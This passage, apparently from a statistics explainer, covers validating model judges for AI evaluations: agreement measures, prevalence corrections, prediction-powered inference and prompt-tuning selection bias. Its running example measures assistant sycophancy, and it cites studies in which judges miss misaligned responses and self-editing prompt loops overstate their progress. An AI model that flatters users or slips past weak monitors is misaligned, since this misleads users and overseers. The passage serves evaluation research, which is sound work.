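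Suppose the annotators find both labels reasonable for 20 of the 100 conversations and, when forced to choose, give the assistant the benefit of the doubt. Judge X matches their labels on the other 80 but gives the opposite label on those 20, so its agreement is 80%. Judge Y matches them on those 20 but mislabels 10 clear cases, so its agreement is 90%. The team would choose Y, even though the annotators would consider every one of X's labels reasonable.

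Guerdan and colleagues propose asking annotators and judges for a "response set", meaning every label that could reasonably apply. They prove that nobody can reconstruct these sets from forced choices alone unless the schema fully specifies how to label items with more than one reasonable answer. A "maybe" option would do this if the instructions told annotators to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" were reasonable. This differs from "cannot tell", which covers missing evidence. Whoever uses the results can then decide how to count the "maybe" cases. A content filter might block them all, while a team estimating sycophancy might report its rate with and without them.

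Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They picked the best judge by various agreement measures, then checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was. In the final version of the paper, they report that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. On toxicity, the judge that ranked best by the response-set standard ranked near the bottom by the usual one.

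The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate people's response sets. They varied the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, across the range they measured in the judge models. For the fluency of summaries, for instance, the range was 0.1 to 0.53. Real annotators might fall anywhere in that range or outside it. When the probability was low, a measure that compared the full distributions of forced choices did almost as well as one that used response sets.

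Guerdan and colleagues suggest that a team that already has forced-choice labels collect both kinds of answer on a small subset and use it to estimate how people resolve doubtful cases. In their experiments, 100 such items worked nearly as well as complete information. The sycophancy team has only 100 items, so it might as well add the "maybe" option and relabel them all.

### The alternative annotator test

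Calderon and colleagues propose a test to help a team decide whether to use a judge or hire another annotator. It requires at least three people to label the same items. The test sets aside one annotator at a time and compares how well that annotator and the judge each agree with the remaining annotators.

Suppose a third annotator, C, joins A and B. All three mark the same six conversations, and each marks four more that nobody else does. To test the lazy judge, which passes everything, the team sets A aside and compares both A's verdicts and the judge's with those of B and C. The judge and A tie on the 90 conversations that A passed. A does better on the six that everyone marked, and the judge does better on the four that only A marked. So the judge is at least as good as A on 94% of conversations, and A is at least as good as the judge on 96%.

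The test then gives the judge an allowance, ε, that reflects how much cheaper it is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test checks whether the judge trails A by significantly less than ε. Here it trails by 2 points, while the strictest value, 0.1, allows 10, and the p-value is about 0.007. The team repeats this for B and C, corrects for running several tests, and calculates the winning rate, which is the share of annotators against whom the judge succeeds. The judge passes if this rate is at least 0.5.

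The lazy judge never detects sycophancy, but it beats all three annotators and passes with a perfect winning rate. Calderon and colleagues noticed a similar problem in a dataset of rated summaries. People gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral 7B passed on that criterion because its scores were similarly skewed. A team studying a rare behaviour should use their alternative version of the test, which reweights the labels to correct for this imbalance.

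The t-test requires at least 30 items, and the researchers found that 50 to 100 were usually enough with a handicap of 0.2. With a handicap of 0.1, the test typically needed 100 to 150 items, which means up to 450 labels from three annotators. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), on removing specific knowledge from models, applied the test with three graduate students, 120 questions and a handicap of 0.1. The judge's winning rate was 0.67, meaning it succeeded against two of the three students. It only had to decide whether an answer matched a known correct one, which is much easier than recognising flattery.

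A team with one trusted expert can use a variant that compares how well the judge and a less expert annotator match the expert. In either version, careless human annotators make the judge look good, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree. They also prove that, by the test's standard, the ideal judge for categorical labels always reproduces the panel's majority vote, even when the majority is wrong.

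### Judges that agree with people as well as people do

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the study of how models respond to users who disagree with them, used a judge to decide whether each model had maintained, softened, abandoned or replaced its original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert on 320 responses, and 0.54 between two experts on 100 of those responses. The researchers conclude that the fine distinctions are hard for everyone. Consistent with this, kappa rose to 0.67 in both comparisons after they merged the four labels into two.

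The judge was not necessarily as good as a second expert. On the responses where the experts agreed, the judge chose their label only 44.9% of the time (85.2% with the merged labels). The experts agreed on 69 of the 100 responses, so the judge matched them on about 31. Even if it had sided with the first expert on every disputed response, it would have matched that expert on at most 62 of the 100. To reach its overall agreement of 70.9%, it must have matched at least 75% of the other 220. The two kappas therefore cover sets of responses on which the judge performed quite differently.

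Similar kappas can also result from different kinds of error. Two people's scattered errors may roughly cancel in the total, but a judge that consistently labelled softened claims as maintained would distort the measured rate.

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, report a result that looks even better for model judges. They tested whether models answer the same request differently when the user's name suggests a different gender or social class. Model judges scored the answers for technicality and helpfulness. Five people, four of them co-authors, also rated 198 answers, with three ratings per answer. The judges' rank correlations with the average human rating were 0.557 for technicality and 0.423 for helpfulness, both higher than the agreement between individual people.

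As Abeliuk and colleagues point out, averaging probably explains this. The average of three ratings contains less random noise than a single rating, so anything that tracks the underlying quality correlates with it more strongly. If every pair of raters has a correlation of r, one more rater of the same quality has this correlation with the average of k others:

r × √(k/(1 + (k − 1)r))

With r = 0.4 and three raters, this gives 0.52, so a judge as noisy as a person would seem to beat human agreement by 0.12. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which predicts how safe streets look to pedestrians, shows the effect with real ratings. Its predictor had a correlation of 0.125 with individual ratings and 0.262 with the average rating for each image. Those averages were still noisy, so even a perfect predictor could have reached only about 0.74.

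A fair comparison would leave out one annotator at a time and measure both that person's ratings and the judge's against the average of the other annotators' ratings, much as the alternative annotator test does. Showing that the judge is better than a person would also require reference labels more reliable than that person's, such as verdicts from specialists who checked the facts without seeing the person's or the judge's labels.

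## Can a judge model checked on a small set replace human labels?

A judge model can label thousands of conversations that people don't have time to read. But any mistakes it makes can shift the overall result, and a small hand-labelled set gives only limited evidence of how much.

Gupta and colleagues describe such a check for Bloom, Anthropic's tool for generating tests of model behaviour. They scored 40 transcripts by hand for how strongly a particular behaviour was present, covering 12 behaviours in all, and had 11 models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.)

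The researchers finished the judge's instructions before they labelled these transcripts, so they couldn't have adjusted the instructions to fit the labels. But they had refined earlier versions in response to mistakes by these two Claude models, and they say this probably helped both here. The ranking of the 11 judges therefore partly reflects which models' mistakes the instructions addressed.

Forty transcripts also leave the correlation uncertain. The usual method converts a correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), builds an interval using a standard error of about √(1.06/(n − 3)) for rankings, and converts the ends back. The resulting intervals are roughly 0.74 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5. There are only three or four transcripts per behaviour on average, too few to show whether either judge is reliable on sycophancy in particular.

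A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate either, which Bloom defines as the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. If a judge scored every transcript one point higher than people did, its ranking would match theirs perfectly, but it would wrongly count every transcript that people scored 6. Gupta and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by sorting the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 matched the human labels most consistently in the low and high groups. The few large disagreements involved, for example, jargon-heavy transcripts or borderline behaviour, and the researchers found no systematic error in them. This comparison by group is better evidence for the elicitation rate than the correlation is, though 40 transcripts can't rule out a modest bias.

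In a separate test, judge models scored each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models were very consistent, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. Consistency makes a result easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct, because a judge can make the same mistake each time.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Suppose the sycophancy team switches to a stronger model as its judge. On the 100 labelled conversations, the new judge flags 8 of the 10 sycophantic ones and 4 of the 90 others, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95.6%. It then flags 12% of 10,000 new conversations.

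Some of those flags are false alarms. Collecting the terms that contain prevalence in the earlier formula for the expected share of flags gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the team, this is 0.0756/0.7556, or 10%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for judge models. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random.

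With 10,000 conversations, the flagged rate itself is precise, with a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. The error rates come from just 100 conversations, though, and the corrected figure changes a lot when either of them moves across its 95% Wilson interval:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95.6% | 10% |
| 80% | 89.1% (low end) | 2% |
| 80% | 98.3% (high end) | 13% |
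| 49% (low end) | 95.6% | 17% |
| 94% (high end) | 95.6% | 8% |

If specificity is at the low end of its range, false alarms alone would account for nearly all the flags. The sensitivity estimate comes from ten conversations, so one more or one fewer detection would change it by 10 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues combine these sources of uncertainty in one formula. If the judge flags a share p of n new conversations, the corrected prevalence is θ, and the golden set contains m₁ sycophantic and m₀ acceptable conversations, then

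variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁]/J²

With the adjustments for small samples, the team's 95% interval is about 3% to 17%. The 100 human labels alone gave 5.5% to 17.4%, so correcting 10,000 judge labels this way slightly widened the interval.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge model corrected with human labels estimates prevalence more precisely than those labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judge labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% at a prevalence of 50%, which is the most favourable case. At a prevalence of 10%, their formula gives a threshold of about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

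The correction can also produce impossible numbers. If the judge flagged only 3% of new conversations, which is below its false-alarm rate, the formula would give a negative prevalence. The correction is even harder to use with graded scales, because the team has to estimate how often the judge gives each score for each true score. A five-point scale has 20 error rates, far too many to estimate from 100 items.

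### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It skips sensitivity and specificity, and estimates the judge's average error directly:

1. Run the judge on all 10,000 new conversations. It flags 12%.
2. Compare the judge with the annotators on the 100 labelled conversations. The judge flags 12 and the annotators marked 10, so it overcounts by 2 percentage points.
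3. Subtract the overcount from the flagged rate, which gives 12% − 2% = 10%.

This works if the labelled conversations are a random sample of the conversations the team wants to measure. The judge can be biased in any way, because the team can estimate its average bias from the sample, subject to sampling error.

The judge improves precision because it agrees with the annotators on most conversations. Only the six disagreements among the 100 conversations contribute to the correction: two that the judge missed and four that it wrongly flagged. The differences between annotator and judge labels have a variance of 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, compared with 0.09 for the human labels themselves. Dividing by 100, adding the small uncertainty in the flagged rate and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.5 points, instead of 3.0 with human labels alone.

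A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate on the labelled set + λ × (judge's rate on new data − judge's rate on the labelled set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones, and is about 0.64 for the team.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
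|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 10% | 3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 10% | 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | 2.5 points |
| PPI++ | 10% | 2.2 points |

This ordering holds more generally. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with randomly chosen labels and large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also show that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest possible variance. Rogan-Gladen is less precise because it uses the golden set only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the number of conversations the annotators marked as direct evidence of prevalence.

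Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using three matchups between Claude Opus 4 and another model. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per matchup, served as the labelled set. Across repeated random splits, the average 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. With Rogan-Gladen it was 76 to 96 points wide, which is almost uninformative for a rate between 0 and 100. Using the judges' verdicts without correction was worse, and in several cases the resulting interval never contained the true win rate.

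But PPI++ didn't improve on the human votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval 24 to 26 points wide. The correction protected the estimate from poor judges, but the judges' J ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46, so their labels could add little information.

The team should also treat its 2.2 points as approximate. The standard error depends on six disagreements, and an estimate based on so few events can easily be too low.

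### When the labelled sample differs from the new data

Suppose the team had enriched its golden set so that half the 100 conversations were sycophantic. At the same error rates, the judge would miss 10 of the 50 sycophantic conversations and wrongly flag about 2 of the others, so it would flag about 8 fewer than the annotators. Prediction-powered inference would add those 8 percentage points to the 12% flagged rate and give a prevalence of 20%, twice the true figure. Rogan-Gladen would still give 10%, because a judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of sycophantic conversations, as long as the conversations themselves are of the same kind.

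This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan-Gladen. Teams often build a labelled set to study a judge's mistakes and then keep using it as the data change. In their simulations, half of the new answers were correct, while the share of correct answers in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout, but prediction-powered inference became biased whenever the two shares differed.

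A team that enriched its set by sampling at known rates can still use the more precise method if it weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) builds this weighting into the estimate. The estimate remains valid even when the judge predicts human labels badly, because the researcher sets the selection probabilities and so knows them exactly.

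Rogan-Gladen has a different weakness, because it requires the judge's error rates to be the same on the new data as on the labelled set. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could change these rates, and a new system prompt could too. Suppose the team tells its assistant to sound less effusive. Sycophancy stays at 10%, but the flattery becomes subtler and the judge catches only half of it. The flagged rate drops from 12% to 9%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 6%. The team would wrongly report that sycophancy had fallen from 10% to 6%, and with 10,000 conversations under each prompt, the drop in flags would be highly statistically significant.

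*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this failure in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Two judges assessed the answers, and both were much worse at assessing Gemma's. For Mistral Large, one of the judges, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. With a shared set of error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind with this judge and 22 points behind with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected scores put Gemma only 12 to 13 points behind. The correction increased the error because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

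No method gave a good answer with judges this poor. Estimating Rogan-Gladen's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated the gap, estimating it at 13 to 15 points.

Fiedler advises estimating J for each model and checking whether the values differ before using the same correction for them. But a shared correction can mislead even when the check finds no clear difference. In mathematics, the difference in J was compatible with zero for both judges and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between them.

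A team can always guarantee the assumption behind prediction-powered inference by drawing its labelled conversations at random. Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge's error rates stay constant, and the team would need fresh human labels to check that. Once it has those labels, it might as well use them for prediction-powered inference. Rogan-Gladen makes most sense when the team can't collect new labels and has good reason to think that only the prevalence has changed.

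### How many human labels to collect

Kim treats the judge as a supplement to human labels and asks how many labels it can save. The answer depends on R², the squared correlation between human labels and the judge's predictions of them. To match the precision of n* human labels using N judge labels, a team needs this many human labels:

n = N/[1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²)]

In Kim's example, where R² is 0.7, a team with 2,000 judge labels needs 65 human labels to match the precision of 200 human labels alone. Adding more judge labels can't reduce the number of human labels needed below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60.

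For the sycophancy team's judge, R² is about 0.49, so 100 human labels plus 10,000 judge labels give about the same precision as 193 human labels alone. Halving the original standard error to 1.5 points would take 400 human labels without the judge and about 210 with it. If the true R² were 0.3, it would take about 283 with the judge. Kim warns that a pilot study can overestimate R² and leave a study with too few labels, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

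Lee and colleagues express the requirement as an interval width. If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and marks 30% of answers correct, about 200 labelled answers, split evenly between correct and incorrect, narrow the Rogan-Gladen interval to just under 10 points. They also propose collecting a small pilot sample, then labelling more of whichever class contributes more uncertainty. For the sycophancy judge, their rule would split 100 labels into about 78 acceptable and 22 sycophantic conversations, which would reduce the standard error only from 3.1 to 3.0 points.

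Kim's version of this idea concentrates human labelling on the types of item where the judge is least reliable. The saving is also modest. In Kim's examples, it reaches 12.9% when the judge is excellent on one type and nearly useless on another, but barely exceeds 2% when the difference is smaller.

Arawjo offers simpler rules of thumb from simulations with evalstats, a free Python package that applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. A judge is worth using when its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, which multiplies the effective number of human labels by about 1.5. Below 0.2, it isn't worth using. For yes-or-no labels, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison, and the software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

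Thirty labels are too few for a rare behaviour, because at a prevalence of 10% they would include only about three sycophantic conversations. The team's judge disagrees with the annotators on 6% of conversations, so a random sample of 30 has a 16% chance of containing no disagreements (0.94³⁰ = 0.16). The method would then treat the judge as perfect, make no correction and add no uncertainty. Arawjo suggests guarding against this by adding two invented items to each condition, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them.

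### Why high agreement can produce false findings

Researchers often report a high kappa between a judge and human raters, then run ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores alone. In Arawjo's simulations with 1–5 ratings, this practice produced the most false positives when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range many papers call "almost perfect". The rate returned to the expected 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the false-positive rate, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

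Agreement statistics mostly reflect whether a judge can tell good items from bad ones. A small bias towards one of the groups being compared barely affects them, but in a test on hundreds of scores it can produce a significant result that looks like a real difference between the groups. The same bias is harder to detect in a noisy judge's scores than in a consistent one's, which probably explains why the risk of mistaking bias for a real difference can rise with agreement. Adding more judge labels makes the problem worse, because it reduces the noise in the estimate but not the bias.

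Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 essays by US students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six models from six providers also scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. In a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the weighted kappa between the models' average and the human scores was 0.66. A researcher who relied on this "substantial agreement" and tested the models' scores would have found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002) and significant differences between three of the six pairs of topics. On average, the models scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and essays on another 0.06 points too low.

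Prediction-powered inference removed the false finding (p = 0.31). Arawjo then redrew the labelled sample 300 times. The corrected test for any difference between topics was significant in 5% of the draws, the expected rate when no difference exists. Using only the 120 human labels would also have avoided the error, but adding the judges made each topic's 30 labels as precise as about 47 human labels alone.

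A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, Arawjo biased a judge towards long answers and had it compare two system prompts, one of which produced shorter and better writing. The judge scored them almost equally, with the better prompt 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per prompt put the better prompt 1.43 points ahead, close to the true difference of 1.5. Agreement between judge and human was 0.83, which did not reveal the bias. The sycophancy team could easily have the same problem, since an instruction not to flatter users may also make replies shorter.

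### Different judges and new data

Judges can disagree enormously about the same material. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* used three of them to score the same 400 responses from a model trained on risky financial advice, with the usual thresholds for misalignment (below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence):

| Judge | Responses counted as misaligned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.85% |
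| GPT-OSS | 5.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% |

Sampling error can't explain a twentyfold gap, because the judges were given the same responses (GPT-4o gave usable scores for 396 of them). A score of 30 evidently isn't equivalent across judges. Correcting each judge against human labels might bring the first two estimates together, but it could hardly help the third, Llama's. If about 10% of the responses were truly misaligned, Llama, which flagged two, would have caught at most one in twenty of those, so its J would be close to zero.

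The study's author also labelled 100 responses by hand, choosing many on which judges disagreed or scores fell near the threshold. GPT-4o's flags were mostly right, though it missed some cases. These are one person's labels on deliberately difficult items, so they can't establish the true rate.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses two judges from different model families to depend less on either one, and averages their estimates of how much training changed each behaviour. If a judge's error rates stay constant, its false alarms cancel out when measuring change. The measured change is then the true change multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so its direction is right as long as J is positive. But averaging two judges doesn't remove errors they share, and training that changes a model's style may also change how often the judges err.

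A judge can do well in one part of a study and poorly in another. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies misalignment that models pick up from harmful material in their prompts. Annotators checked the judge on 320 responses without knowing which condition each came from. Kappa between judge and annotators was 0.87, with 85% sensitivity and 98.9% specificity, which implies that the judge caught 40 of 47 misaligned responses.

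An independent rater then checked 80 responses, mostly from follow-up experiments but including some near the threshold. The judge had flagged 14 of these, all correctly, but the rater found 20 more failures that the judge had missed, so its sensitivity was 14 out of 34, or 41%. Applying Rogan-Gladen with the original error rates would give a misalignment rate of about 20% for the 80 responses, whereas the rater found 42.5%. The near-threshold cases make this set unusually hard, but they also show how much a judge's sensitivity depends on which failures it is tested on. The study therefore treats the judge's rates in the follow-up experiments as underestimates.

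A much larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), used 6,642 human labels to check several judges common in safety research. Earlier validation had found that the judges agreed closely with people, but in the audit their accuracy fell close to chance for some combinations of tested model, type of test and subject. The audit labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the many easy cases that any judge would pass. Its figures therefore don't measure accuracy on ordinary traffic or how many harmful responses the flagging judge missed. To measure misses, a team has to label some of the conversations its judge has passed, and do so again whenever it tests a different kind of model or conversation.

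## How much does tuning a prompt on the set inflate its score?

A team that tunes a prompt on a labelled set writes several versions, scores each one on the set and keeps the best. On average, that version's score is too high, even if every label is correct. Statisticians call this error selection bias, or the winner's curse.

### Twenty equally good prompts

Suppose the sycophancy team writes 20 system prompts that, unknown to the team, all produce acceptable replies in exactly 90% of conversations. The team tests each prompt on 100 conversations. The standard error is 3 points, so by chance some prompts will score 87% and others 93%. The team keeps the top-scoring prompt, which did best only by luck.

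How lucky that prompt is depends on c, the average value of the largest of several random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.16 for 5, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The winning score is too high by

average inflation = c × standard error

which is 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points. The team would typically report 95% or 96% for a prompt that is no better than the other 19, and on the next 100 conversations it would probably score about 90%.

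This assumes that the prompts' errors are independent. In practice, the team tests all 20 on the same user messages. If these happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't help any one prompt to win. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts causes selection bias. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of r,

average inflation = c × standard error × √(1 − r)

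and with r = 0.5 the inflation falls to about 4 points.

The bell curve slightly exaggerates the problem, because no prompt can score more than 100%. An exact calculation for independent errors gives 5.2 points instead of 5.6. Here is the same calculation for other set sizes and numbers of prompts, all with a true rate of 90%:

| Prompts tried | 50 items | 100 items | 400 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
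| 2 | 2.4 points | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few prompts. With 100 items, trying five prompts inflates the best score by more than one standard error, while going from 20 prompts to 100 adds only 1.5 points. Quadrupling the number of items roughly halves the inflation.

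The usual confidence interval doesn't account for prompt tuning, because it assumes the team chose the prompt before seeing any scores. For the highest-scoring of 20 equally good prompts with independent errors, the 95% Wilson interval misses the true rate 38% of the time.

### When some prompts really are better

Real prompts differ in quality, so the winner usually deserves part of its lead. Suppose the true pass rates of the 20 prompts have a standard deviation of s, and the independent errors in their scores have a standard deviation of e. If both follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead over the average prompt that is real is

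s²/(s² + e²)

With s and e both at 3 points, the best-scoring prompt scores about 7.9 points above the average. Half of that lead is a real improvement, so the team has found a prompt about 4 points better than average but will overstate its score by about 4 points.

The ratio of s to e helps explain why two older studies of prompt selection got different results. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested how well researchers can choose a prompt using only five labelled examples. The models had to complete facts, such as where Dante was born, and each type of fact had about 12 candidate prompts. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement. The study used GPT-3 and older models, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems, but five examples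 are a very noisy basis for choosing among a dozen prompts with any model.

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) had far more data in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*. They prompted GPT-4 to judge whether documents were relevant to search queries, and compared its answers with 3,000 human labels. They then split the labels randomly into two halves, picked the prompt with the highest kappa on one half and tested it on the other. They repeated this 1,000 times. The prompt picked from 32 candidates beat the most basic one on the unseen half every time, and the prompt picked from 42 paraphrases beat the original wording 989 times.

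The 1,000 splits overlap, so their results are not independent. Beating the starting prompt is also an easier test than matching the winning score. Still, the result makes sense given how much the prompts differed. Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across the 32 prompts and from 0.50 to 0.72 across the paraphrases, while its standard error with 1,500 labels is about 0.02. With 100 labels, the standard error would be about 0.08, as large as the gap between the original wording (0.64) and the best paraphrase (0.72).

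### Three things a team can tune

Tuning the tested model's **system prompt** on the set inflates its measured alignment, as in the example of the 20 prompts. Testing 20 prompts on 100 messages each would take 2,000 hand labels, so few teams will try that many prompts.

Tuning the **judge's prompt or rubric** inflates judge-human agreement. This needs no new labels, so a team can try 100 versions in an afternoon. Agreement of about 90% on 100 items has the same 3-point standard error as before, so the table above applies too. Its bottom row is realistic here. Bloom's researchers avoided this problem by finishing their judge's instructions before labelling the test transcripts.

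A team can also raise the score by changing the **labels**. In the running example, the first judge's verdicts differed from the annotators' labels on 11 of the 100 conversations. If the annotators reread those 11 alongside the judge's explanations and change five labels to match its verdicts, agreement rises from 89% to 94%, although the judge hasn't changed. Some of the five changes may correct real mistakes, but the annotators may also have accepted a wrong verdict because its explanation sounded convincing.

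Revising labels this way can still be good practice. Thomas and colleagues report that staff at Microsoft's search engine Bing use disagreements between the judge and trained assessors to revise both the golden set and the judge. When disagreement shifts a lot, staff side with the judge as often as with the assessors. The revised labels may well be better, but they can't fairly test a judge whose disagreements with assessors prompted the revisions.

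*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, shows how to review disagreements without this bias. Two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, disagreed on 252 of 3,000 responses. One of the study's authors labelled all 252, plus 252 on which the judges had agreed, without seeing the judges' verdicts. With the two groups weighted by how common they were, the author's labels matched DeepSeek's on 91.4% of responses and Claude's on 90.0%. Including responses on which the judges agreed gave the author a chance to catch mistakes that both had made.

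Score inflation can compound if a team tunes its judge on 100 conversations and then uses that judge to choose a system prompt on the same 100 messages, because both steps select for luck.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this inflation in systems that edit their own prompts. Each run repeats the following loop for 20 generations:

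1. A model reads its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then writes four new versions of the instruction.
2. The loop scores each version on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items.
3. If the best version scores higher than the current instruction, it becomes the new instruction.

The main experiment used two small models, the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they seek (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The starting instructions were single sentences, such as "Classify the question." Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran each setting eight times. They drew the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the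 scoring.

They also tested the instructions on 600 held-out items that the loop never used. In this table, inflation is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy, and the real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction. All figures are in percentage points.

| Task and model size | Inflation: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Real gain: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
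|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The loop's own records were most misleading on Banking77 with 16 items, where scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points during the run while accuracy on the held-out items fell slightly.

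A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, where there was plenty of room for improvement. On the other two tasks, the loops found little real improvement with any set size.

### Why the loops overstate their progress

Hu and Tang explain these results with a model much like the calculation for the 20 prompts. Each measured gain is the sum of a true gain, an error shared by all four new versions, and an error specific to each version. The shared error arises because the loop compares all four with the same current instruction on the same items. The specific errors make the best-scoring version look better than it is, with c equal to 1.03 for four candidates. In a separate set of runs, they scored every version on held-out items and found that with 16 selection items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead over the average version was real.

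The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction. Having so few real improvements makes the bias worse, because a team accepts a harmful rewrite only when chance raises its score above the current prompt's. Suppose a new prompt is truly 3 points worse than the old one and the comparison has a standard error of 3 points. The new prompt will score higher 16% of the time. When it does, it will look about 1.6 points better on average, so the team will overstate its value by about 4.6 points.

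For versions accepted in the first generation, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 items, and Hu and Tang observed 9.1. Its predictions were much less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77, for instance, it predicted 7.0 points, but the actual figure was 12.9, based on only four accepted versions. The formula therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the typical bias but can't correct a particular score.

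Inflation grew as the loops reused the same items. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 in the last ten, after adjusting for how easy each set was for the starting instruction. However, each later acceptance added less inflation than the model predicted for a fresh set. One likely reason is that the current instruction already has a lucky score on these items, which makes it hard to beat. This may keep out good rewrites as well as harmful ones.

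### Prompt optimisers and better starting points

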